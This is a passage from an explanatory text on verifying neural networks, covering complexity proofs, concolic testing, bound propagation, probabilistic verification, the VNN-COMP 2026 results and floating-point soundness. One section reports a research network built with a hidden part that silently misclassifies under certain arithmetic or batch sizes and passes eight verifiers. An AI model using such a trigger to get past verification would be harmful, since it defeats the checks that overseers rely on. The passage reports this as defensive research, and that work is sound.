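The bound extends to several layers. The first layer of an ACAS Xu network can divide the inputs into at most 2,369,936 regions. Within each region, the sums in the second layer are again linear in the five inputs, so the second layer can divide the region into at most 2,369,936 parts. The same limit applies to each later layer, so six layers can produce at most about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns. This is far fewer than 2³⁰⁰, but still too many for any computer to list.

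The bound doesn't help with images. Even a small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and when a layer has no more units than the network has inputs, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so the formula rules nothing out.

### Finding one violation is NP-complete

A cleverer method might avoid listing the patterns, but the problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that solves any NP-complete problem quickly in all cases. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it.

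*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the first proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. The problem is to decide whether some input satisfies a set of linear conditions on the inputs and outputs, for example whether any x makes y > 0.5. The proof translates 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to find true or false values that satisfy every clause.

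Each variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not b" becomes 1 − b. The clause above becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

If a and c are 0 and b is 1, the clause is false and the expression is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. In every other case the expression is 1, because the ReLU keeps it at 1 even when two or three parts of the clause are true. The network's output is the sum of these expressions for all the clauses. With m clauses, some input produces the output m exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast verifier for all networks would also be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

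Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. In one, Katz and colleagues tried to exclude inputs other than 0 and 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for some very small ε. At x = 0.5 the expression is 0, so the requirement allows 0.5. Requiring the expression to equal ε would exclude it, since for x between 0 and 1 only 0 and 1 give that value.

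The other gap concerns the certificate. Katz and colleagues used the violating input itself, without showing that one can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead. Given a pattern, the problem becomes a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities that can be solved in polynomial time. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for networks with a fixed number of ReLU units, however many other parts they have. Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

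NP-completeness concerns the worst case. In the same paper, Katz and colleagues introduced a method, also named Reluplex, that splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to. They used it to prove several properties of the 300-unit ACAS Xu networks, for instance that the network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Later verifiers avoid many more splits by bound propagation, which calculates limits on each unit's value.

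### Counting violations is harder still

Finding one violation doesn't show whether violations are common or rare. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies the problem of counting them. If the inputs have a fixed number of decimals and are all equally likely, dividing the count by the number of possible inputs gives the probability of a violation, just as counting the inputs that follow a program path gives the probability of that path.

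They prove that this counting problem is #P-complete. A #P problem is to count the certificates, whereas an NP problem is to decide whether any exist. The proof reuses the 3-SAT translation, with inputs restricted to 0 and 1. The property is that the output never equals m, and each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one input for which the network outputs m. Counting violations therefore counts the formula's solutions, which is a known #P-complete problem. With k variables, the probability of a violation is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵏ, so computing it exactly is just as hard.

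The exact method of Marzari and colleagues runs an ordinary verifier twice on a box of inputs, once to look for a violation and once to look for a safe input. If it finds both, it cuts the box in half and repeats the process on each half. When it finishes, every box is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and the sizes of the unsafe boxes add up to the total size of the unsafe region.

The faster method, CountingProVe, estimates the number of violations. It samples violations, cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the exact method can handle the remaining box, then scales the result back up. It makes 350 estimates, lowers each by about 1.4%, and takes the smallest as a lower bound. The chance that all 350 are too high is less than 1%. Doing the same for the safe inputs gives an upper bound on violations.

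| Network | Exact violation rate | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 64 units | 55.22%, in 196 minutes | 54.13% to 57.5%, in 34 minutes |
| 5 inputs, 64 units | none after 24 hours | 48.59% to 52.22%, in 124 minutes |
| 10 inputs, 64 units | none after 24 hours | 74.25% to 77.23%, in 300 minutes |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 (5 inputs, 300 units) | none after 24 hours | 2.35% to 5.22%, in 240 minutes |

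An ordinary verifier took about 8 seconds to find a single violation in that ACAS Xu network, so counting violations takes much longer than finding one.

The estimates are also too coarse for rare failures. Marzari and colleagues tried CountingProVe on a second property, which all 45 ACAS Xu networks satisfy. The five intervals they report start at 0% and end between 2.26% and 2.88%, which is too wide to distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails 2% of the time.

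### Narrow networks

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) shows that verification can be hard even for very narrow networks. It considers networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only a few units in each layer, but any number of layers. Verification takes polynomial time with one unit per layer and is NP-complete with four. With three, it is NP-complete if the input has to come from a particular set of numbers, and counting the inputs from that set for which the output is zero is #P-complete.

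The 3-SAT translation above needs a separate input for every variable. Bournez and colleagues instead encode all the variables as the base-4 digits of one number, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. The network extracts one digit at a time, layer by layer, and checks the clauses as it goes.

In the base 4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network's output can change gradually in the gap between these ranges. Ordinary binary would not work because numbers just below and just above one half start with different digits, and the network's output cannot jump between them.

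Most numbers between 0 and 1 are not valid codes, but verification has to cover them too. Bournez and colleagues add a small subnetwork that outputs zero only very close to a valid code. They need the fourth unit to carry its result through the remaining layers. It is still unknown whether three units are enough for arbitrary inputs, and the case of two units is also open.

Depth alone may make verification hard because each added layer can multiply the number of patterns. With one input and three units per layer, each layer can split every existing interval into at most four, so L layers allow up to 4ᴸ patterns.

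### DeepConcolic

These results rule out an efficient search of all patterns in every network, but a tester may be content with a sample of them. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, presented the first concolic tester for neural networks, DeepConcolic. It works towards a list of coverage goals, each written as a formula. The simplest measure is neuron coverage, the share of hidden units that at least one test turns on. For unit i in layer k, with weighted sum u, the goal is

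there is an input x such that uₖ,ᵢ(x) ≥ 0

The tool starts with one image. Among the units that no test has turned on, it picks the one whose weighted sum has come closest to zero in any test so far, after rescaling the layers to make them comparable. It then sets up a linear program in which all units in earlier layers stay on or off as they were in that test, the chosen unit turns on, and the new image differs from that test's image as little as possible. A solution becomes the next test. If there is none, the unit might still turn on with a different pattern in the earlier layers, so the failure does not prove that it never can.

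On the two-unit network, a first test of x = −1 leaves both units off. If the tool then solves for an input that turns on h₂, the nearest solution is x = 1. This input also turns on h₁, so neuron coverage is complete after two tests.

A more demanding goal is to find two tests between which a pair of units in neighbouring layers both change state while the rest of the earlier layer stays the same. Sun and colleagues adapted this goal from MC/DC, a coverage measure for conditions in ordinary code. According to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021), industrial standards for safety-critical software in cars and aircraft require techniques such as MC/DC.

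Sun and colleagues tried the tool on networks that classify small images, using handwritten digits from MNIST and colour photographs of ten kinds of object from CIFAR-10. They do not state the sizes of the networks. The tool measured the distance between two images either by the largest change to any pixel or by the number of pixels changed. A test image counted as an adversarial example if the network gave it a different label from that of the nearest image with a known label.

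| Images | Distance measure | Neuron coverage | Adversarial examples among the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | largest change | 97.60% | 13.93% |
| MNIST | pixels changed | 95.91% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | largest change | 84.98% | 0.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels changed | 98.63% | 5.59% |

DeepXplore, an earlier tool that searches with gradients, reached between 78% and 83% on the same networks. It finished in seconds, whereas DeepConcolic had a time limit of 12 hours.

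Some of the adversarial examples are striking because they differ from the original image by only one brightness level out of 255 or by a single pixel. Others may be less so, because the limit allowed changes to as many as 100 pixels, about an eighth of an MNIST image, and after so many changes the original label may no longer be right. DeepConcolic cannot check whether the label still applies. It treats all images within the limit as showing the same thing, as the local robustness property does.

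Sun and colleagues also looked for pairs of nearby images that produce very different outputs. For one MNIST image, a million random pairs gave a ratio of output change to input change of at most 3.23, while DeepConcolic reached 10.38. It did so by numerical optimisation, without path conditions or a constraint solver.

### One or two pixels at a time

DeepCheck, Gopinath and colleagues' tool, searches within a single activation pattern. It runs the network on an image, records the pattern, and makes one pixel symbolic while holding the others fixed. It then uses a solver to look for a value of that pixel that keeps the pattern but changes the label. Because only one pixel varies, each unit's condition is just an upper or lower limit on that pixel's value. Even so, Gopinath and colleagues report that the path condition can take considerable time to build and is hard to solve because the formulas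 are so long.

The example network has 784 inputs and four layers of ten units, and it labels 92% of MNIST digits correctly. For one picture of a 3, the tool found exactly one pixel that changes the label to 8 when turned black.

DeepCheck finds such pixels faster by using the linear formula that the network computes within the pattern. The formula multiplies each pixel by a coefficient, and the tool ranks the pixels by scores based on these coefficients. The vulnerable pixel ranked 21st, whereas a scan from the top left corner would have reached it on the 346th try. The 39 highest-ranked pixels form 741 pairs, 93 of which allow a two-pixel attack. In 55 of these, neither pixel works alone.

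DeepCheck keeps the search manageable by staying within one pattern. A failed search therefore proves little, because it leaves out every change that switches a unit on or off and so leads to another pattern.

*NeuroSPF* (Usman, Noller and colleagues, 2021) takes a more general approach, translating a network into Java so that an existing symbolic execution tool for Java programs can analyse it. On a ten-layer MNIST network with one symbolic pixel, it took 54 seconds to find that raising the pixel from 0 to 218 changes the label from 8 to 9.

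Running a network in NeuroSPF is slow even without symbolic inputs. A 15-layer CIFAR-10 network with 890,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, normally labels 100 images in 0.1 seconds but took 1,908 seconds in NeuroSPF. Usman and colleagues expect that an analysis with all inputs symbolic will not scale without special shortcuts.

### Bounding a probability from some of the patterns

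As with ordinary programs, a tool that has explored only some of the paths can still bound a probability. *Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) does this with a tool called SpaceScanner. The tool runs the network on concrete inputs, collects the constraints for each new response, and rejects inputs whose response it has already seen. It then measures how much of the input space the constraints cover.

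Suppose a tool analyzing the two-unit network has explored the pattern with both units off and the one with only h₁ on. The violations found so far have probability 1/8 and the unexplored inputs have probability 1/4, so the probability that y > 0.5 is between 1/8 and 3/8. After the tool explores the third pattern, both bounds equal 1/4.

The interval is sound at every stage, so an engineer can stop the analysis at any time. Converse and colleagues use SpaceScanner to analyse the fairness, robustness and sensitivity of networks. However, the interval is at least as wide as the total probability of the unexplored inputs, so if a network spreads its inputs over billions of patterns, the interval may still be very wide after a tool has explored thousands. Probabilistic branch and bound, a later approach, avoids listing patterns by dividing the inputs into boxes and bounding the output on each.

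### Covering units and covering branches

DeepConcolic's coverage figures are weaker evidence than the branch coverage that engineers report for ordinary programs. Programmers write a branch because some case needs different treatment. In the function h that DART tested, the program could crash only if 2x = x + 10. Tests that never take that branch miss a case the programmer included on purpose, and a reviewer can read the code and ask what the branch should do. A ReLU unit's threshold comes from training. Nobody decided that the inputs on one side of it needed different treatment, so when the unit turns on, there is usually no requirement to check the network's behavior against.

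Inputs that violate the property can also share an activation pattern with inputs that satisfy it, so tests can cover every unit or every pattern and still miss the failures. In the two-unit network, the single test x = 2 turns on both units and gives y = 0, so it passes with 100% neuron coverage. The tests −1, 0.2 and 1.8 cover all three feasible patterns and give outputs of 0, 0.2 and 0.2. They all pass too, although a quarter of the inputs violate the property. For the function h, by contrast, any set of tests that covers all three paths triggers the crash.

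The symbolic query finds the violation in the network. It adds y > 0.5 to a path condition and covers every input on that path at once. DeepConcolic instead uses its solver to generate tests that reach units, and checks the property only on those tests.

On MNIST, DeepConcolic's two distance measures led to nearly the same neuron coverage, but one produced adversarial examples 26 times as often as the other. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, reports that coverage measures often correlate only weakly with finding errors. It also reports that coverage measures are less effective for choosing which images to test than measures of how uncertain the network is or how unusual an image is compared with the training data.

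Guo and colleagues are cautious about concolic testing. They say that networks lack explicit control flow, which makes the symbolic encoding "inherently ambiguous", and that the method's "relatively shallow representation" of behaviour limits its effectiveness. "Ambiguous" seems wrong for ReLU networks, because the path condition describes exactly the inputs that share an activation pattern. The second criticism is stronger, because an activation pattern has no obvious meaning in terms of doors or digits.

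Neuron coverage may still have a modest use in finding units that no test turns on. The tests have not exercised the weights that lead out of such a unit, and an engineer might want to know why. Later versions of DeepConcolic also include goals based on features the network has learned, rather than on single units. Berthier and colleagues describe these goals as a step towards covering what the features mean.

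## Proving bounds on a network's outputs

A network can have too many activation patterns for a tool to explore one at a time in the time available. Modern verifiers mostly avoid this by computing bounds on the output that hold for many patterns at once. If those bounds rule out a violation, the verifier doesn't need to check the patterns individually.

The two-unit network from the previous section is enough to show how this works. Its output is

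y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

for x between −2 and 2. The output stays at 0 until x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls back to 0 at x = 2, so its true range is 0 to 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.2.

### Intervals and straight lines

Interval propagation replaces every number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit. Since x lies between −2 and 2, the first unit lies between 0 and 2. The second unit's sum, x − 1, lies between −3 and 1, so the unit lies between 0 and 1. The output is largest when the first unit is 2 and the second is 0, and smallest when the first is 0 and the second is 1. This puts y between −2 and 2, which is correct but too wide to prove the property.

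The upper limit of 2 can never occur, because the first unit reaches 2 only at x = 2 and the second is 0 only when x is at most 1. Intervals don't capture how quantities that depend on the same input are related, and in a deep network the resulting error builds up from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation keeps some of this connection by bounding each unit with straight lines. If a unit's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

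αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line goes through the origin, and the verifier can choose its slope.

For an upper limit on y, the verifier needs the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second:

y ≤ (x + 2)/2 − 2α(x − 1)

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its largest value is at one of the ends. It is 6α at x = −2 and 2 − 2α at x = 2. With α = 0 the upper limit is 2, no better than before, and with α = 1 it is 6. The best choice is α = 1/4, where both ends give 1.5. The same calculation for the lower limit gives −1, so the range has shrunk to between −1 and 1.5, but 1.5 is still more than 1.2.

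These slopes are the α in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won this year's international competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes the developers' description of the tool, which adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on a GPU, much as a training program adjusts a network's weights.

### Branch and bound

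When the limits are inconclusive, the verifier splits the problem and tries again on each part. Here it can split at x = 1, where the second unit switches on.

When x is between −2 and 1, the second unit is off and the first outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. When x is between 1 and 2, both units are on. Intervals alone would still give a range of −1 to 2 here, but the verifier can keep the linear expression y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which lies between 0 and 1. Together the two parts give the exact range of y, 0 to 1, which proves that y never exceeds 1.2. The verifier did not have to split the left part further, even though it contains two activation patterns.

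This method is called branch and bound. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe the general loop:

1. Take a region from the list of undecided regions, which at first contains only the whole input space.
2. Compute limits on the output for that region.
3. If the limits show that every input in it violates the property, stop and report a violation.
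4. If they show that every input satisfies the property, discard the region.
5. Otherwise, split the region and put the parts back on the list.

If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

A verifier can split the range of an input or the state of a unit. Splitting inputs works well when a network has only a few. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each once would give 2³⁰⁷² regions. For networks with this many inputs, a verifier usually picks a unit whose state is uncertain and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases.

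With many inputs, the condition that a unit is on usually cuts the region at a slant, so what remains is no longer a simple box. The β in α,β-CROWN deals with this. Take the part of the example where both units are on and y = 2 − x, and suppose the verifier still works with the original box from −2 to 2. The limit would then be 4. But x − 1 is never negative in this part, so adding a multiple of it can only raise the expression:

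y ≤ 2 − x + β(x − 1), for any β ≥ 0

With β = 1, the x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. The verifier uses the condition without having to represent the slanted region.

In the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially, as expected for an NP-complete problem. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 competition, gives an idea of how much splitting helps in practice. It searches for a counterexample with gradients, then tries linear relaxation, and never splits. It found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Most of the proofs therefore need a stronger method.

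### Bounding a probability with boxes

The same loop can bound the probability of a violation. Boetius and colleagues' version continues past the first violation and separately adds up the probabilities of the regions it has proved safe and those it has proved unsafe. The unsafe total is a lower bound on the probability of a violation, and 1 minus the safe total is an upper bound.

Take the stricter property from the previous section, that y must not exceed 0.5, and assume again that every x is equally likely. The true probability of a violation is 1/4. If the tool keeps halving whatever is undecided, the bounds develop like this:

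| Split at | Newly decided | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 to 0 is safe | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | nothing | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 2 are safe | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.75 to 1.25 is unsafe | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 0.625 and 1.375 | 0.625 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.375 are unsafe | 3/16 | 1/4 |

Each further round halves the gap. Boetius and colleagues prove that the bounds converge under mild conditions, but the tool can still fail to reach a verdict if the true probability equals the threshold. If the requirement here were a probability below 1/4, the tool would keep splitting forever.

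The tool splits inputs rather than units because this produces boxes, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its range. Splitting on units would produce regions with slanted sides, whose probabilities take a lot of computation. This makes unit splitting, the most effective technique for large networks, hard to use for probabilities.

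The results are good for networks with few inputs. Boetius and colleagues used branch and bound to repeat an experiment that Converse and colleagues had run with SpaceScanner, their concolic tool. The experiment measured how likely an ACAS Xu network is to give each possible advice when two of its five inputs vary slightly. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes per problem on average, and branch and bound took 21 seconds on a slower computer. The two experiments used different reference inputs, but that can hardly explain a roughly 90-fold difference in speed.

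They also measured how often three ACAS Xu networks violate a safety property, and compared their bounds with exact rates that Marzari and colleagues had computed with another tool:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
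| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

These bounds are certain, whereas the CountingProVe estimates in the previous section had a small chance of being wrong. But they are too loose to establish very low failure rates. To show that a network fails less than once in a million cases, the tool would have to prove all but a millionth of the input probability safe, but after an hour it had left 0.2% to 0.7% undecided.

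The number of inputs is the other limit. Boetius and colleagues built a series of test problems from US census data, in which a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The property to verify is a fairness requirement that compares how often the network predicts the higher income for women and for men. With seven inputs, the tool finished in less than 30 minutes, but with eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations, it did not finish within an hour. Making the network larger had little effect, even with 10,000 units in a layer. The researchers found this surprising and suspect that the task was too simple for the larger networks to learn anything more complicated.

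Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, use samples to decide where to split a region, because halving it ignores where the safe and unsafe inputs meet. Their tool runs the network on random inputs, keeps mostly those whose outputs are close to the limit, and builds a regression tree from them. The tree divides the region into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls, and CROWN then tries to prove each box safe or unsafe.

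In the small example, the samples would show that the output crosses 0.5 near x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. If the tree cut the input range at 0.48, 0.52, 1.48 and 1.52, linear relaxation could decide everything except two narrow strips. Testing only five boxes would therefore show that the probability of a violation is between 0.24 and 0.26. Unlucky samples can slow the analysis without making its answer wrong, because every decided box has a proof.

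Li and colleagues report speedups of up to ten times over basic branch and bound. Their method handles inputs with Gaussian noise, which has no upper or lower limit, so they begin with a box that contains nearly all of the probability, for example 99.999%, and leave the rest undecided. With that box, the method could never prove a failure rate below one in 100,000, and an engineer who needed a lower rate would have to start with a larger box.

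### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, running them all on rented computers of equal cost. Each test, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The competition had thirteen tools in 2026, up from the seven in 2025 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

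The main track in 2026 had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and received no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79% and 78%.

A selection of benchmarks shows where the winner still has difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
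|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| VGG16 images | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Hard instances from robustly trained networks | not listed | 60 | 63.3% |

Verification of the ACAS Xu networks has become faster since 2017. The original verification took from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN usually needed less than three seconds.

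A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest network, VGG16, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the VGG16 instances. Difficulty depends more on how many units could be either on or off within the input region, and on how loose the relaxation of each one is.

These shares don't predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new network. Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its instances, the participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, and most teams can tune their tools to the benchmarks. The 60 instances in the table's last row come from a larger test, whose results are a useful correction to these shares. In that test, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties and ran out of time on 5% of them. On one network, it ran out of time on 14%.

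Researchers had trained those networks specifically to make robustness provable, which lowered their accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images with every colour value allowed to change by up to 2/255, the network with the better provable robustness of the two classified 83.5% of test images correctly and was proved robust on 66.0%. With changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers label more than 95% of images correctly but have no such proofs.

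### Wrong answers

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. For most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If two tools make the same mistake and no one finds the counterexample, both get the points.

Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one penalty in the main track. Ladner and colleagues count missing or invalid counterexamples as penalties along with wrong verdicts, so a penalty doesn't always mean a wrong verdict. Agate had 955 penalties, which its developer blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and α,β-CROWN one.

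Two benchmarks test whether verifiers give correct answers. The first turns logical formulas into networks, using a translation like the one in the proof that verification is NP-hard. The organisers know whether each formula has a solution, so they know the right answer for each network. Four tools solved all 100 instances, while SuperSimple answered 14 wrongly. The second, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from the usual search methods. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed this benchmark, solved 59 of the 60 instances and received its only penalty on the other. NeuralSAT received eight penalties.

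A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT received full points because no tool found a counterexample, but the rules can't establish whether its proofs are correct. The result might be a real advance. It could also be a mistake, since ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances and had ten penalties elsewhere. Written proofs that a separate program could check would settle the question, and the organisers name these as a long-term goal.

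### Transformers and large models

Transformers are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input. For a number a between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic bounds a(1 − a) between 0 and 1, although it never exceeds 1/4. Such a product can't be made linear by splitting it into finitely many cases, as a ReLU can by treating on and off separately, so a verifier has to keep splitting the ranges until the error is small enough.

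Language models are also much larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG16. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 350 gigabytes, while the GPU that most tools used in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. Several GPUs can help with the search by working on different regions at the same time, and Boetius and colleagues' tool can similarly use them to bound several probabilities at once. But extra GPUs don't reduce the number of regions or tighten the limits, and each region requires a huge calculation for a model of this size.

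In the sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies 30 numbers per sentence. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model. The NeuralSAT team has started work on GPT models with a method called ZonoGPT. The transformers in the competition's dedicated benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and so far no verifier there has handled anything close to a deployed language model.

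### The network that runs

All of these proofs concern a network as a mathematical function, usually with exact real numbers. A computer runs the network with rounded numbers, and the rounding depends on how the program does the arithmetic.

The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, so it can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. From left to right,

1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 2

but

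2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

because each added 1 disappears. In 64-bit numbers both sums give 2. A unit in a network may add up hundreds of products, and a GPU divides such a sum among many processors. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier's bounds can hold for the mathematical network but fail for the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers allow for their own rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. This guarantees that the interval contains the exact result, but not every result a computer could produce by adding in a different order. For the first sum above, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 2. Adding in the second order gives 0, which is outside the interval.

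To test whether this matters in practice, Szász and colleagues took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a hidden part that reacts to the computer it runs on. The network read 98.11% of the test images correctly under some conditions, but only 0.11% under others, where the hidden part changed the answers. Two versions reacted to the number format, one failing with 32-bit numbers and the other with 64-bit numbers, and three reacted to the order of additions.

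The effect could be sensitive to batch size. With the same software on the same GPU, one of the networks classified 0.11% of the images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

They then asked eight verifiers to check the networks on 100 images. For the number format, each verifier got the version that fails in the format the verifier itself doesn't use:

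| Verifiers | Number format | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | found | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | missed | found | found | missed |

β-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, and it gave the same results in all three configurations the researchers tried. The verifiers that found the harder version probably did so by luck, because they use wider intervals or happen to add in a different order.

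Some of the four columns matter more than others. The easy version misbehaved in five of the eight combinations of software, hardware and group size that the researchers tested, the harder version in one and the hardest in none. Missing the hardest version is therefore a failure in principle that did not show up in these tests, though Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should be ready for any order in which a computer might do the arithmetic. The number format is more serious, because most of the verifiers calculated with 64-bit numbers and approved a network that fails with 32-bit numbers, which are at least as common in practice.

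Someone has to build such a network on purpose. In a network that came from ordinary training, rounding usually changes the output very little, and a proof with some margin will probably hold. But near a decision boundary, even a small change can change the classification. Szász and colleagues cite work by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who produced wrong classifications just by changing the order of operations. A company that installs someone else's network also can't assume that nobody tampered with the weights.

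### Counterexamples and rounding

Rounding also affects reported violations. A verifier may report an input that violates the property by a very small margin, and another program may run the network on the same input and find no violation.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample if it missed the conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. One tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the looser version, and both would count as correct.

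The 2026 rules are stricter and require the input to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers run it through a specific version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program, on an ordinary processor. If the output clearly violates the property, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but no other tool loses points.

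This is a sensible way to run a competition because anyone can repeat the check, but it doesn't settle which network the proofs are about. The organisers acknowledge that ONNX Runtime rounds too, and that a borderline case might give a different result on another system. An engineer who wants to know whether a counterexample matters in practice should run it on the computer that will control the machine.

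### Verifying a particular arithmetic

Szász and colleagues also prove that the limits from interval methods hold for the network that runs if the order of additions is fixed and known, and the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding. A verifier built for one specific computer could therefore give limits that hold for networks running on that computer.

Everything has to stay the same, because a new graphics card, an updated library or a different group size could change the order of operations and make the proof invalid. The operator may also have to give up some of the speed gained by letting a GPU vary how it divides the work. This could be acceptable for a controller in an aircraft or a lift, which runs the same small network on the same chip for years, but it would be much harder for a large model that a company runs on thousands of GPUs.

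Without a fixed order, the verifier has to cover all of them. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard. A standard error bound from numerical analysis avoids the search. For n numbers added in any order with ordinary rounding to the nearest value, the error is at most

(n − 1) × ε × (the sum of the absolute values)

where ε is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For the sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, this allows an error of about 6, so the interval runs from −4 to 8 and includes the 0 that was missing. Such a margin is cheap to compute, but it must be added at every unit, and in a deep network the limits could become too wide to prove anything. It also assumes that the library really does add up the products. Some libraries rearrange the calculation more thoroughly to save time, and the bound would then need adjusting.

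### Quantised networks

Another option is to quantise the network, which means storing its numbers with only a few bits, often as 8-bit integers. This also makes the network smaller and faster. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits into the available bits. Rounding happens only at known places, where the program shortens a result, and the rounding error has a fixed limit. Szász and colleagues mention this kind of arithmetic as a promising way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network.

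Exact verification may become harder, though. A ReLU has two straight pieces, while rounding to 8 bits makes a staircase with up to 256 steps, and the verifier may have to consider each step separately. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2021) that verifying quantised networks bit by bit is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe such problems are harder than any in NP.

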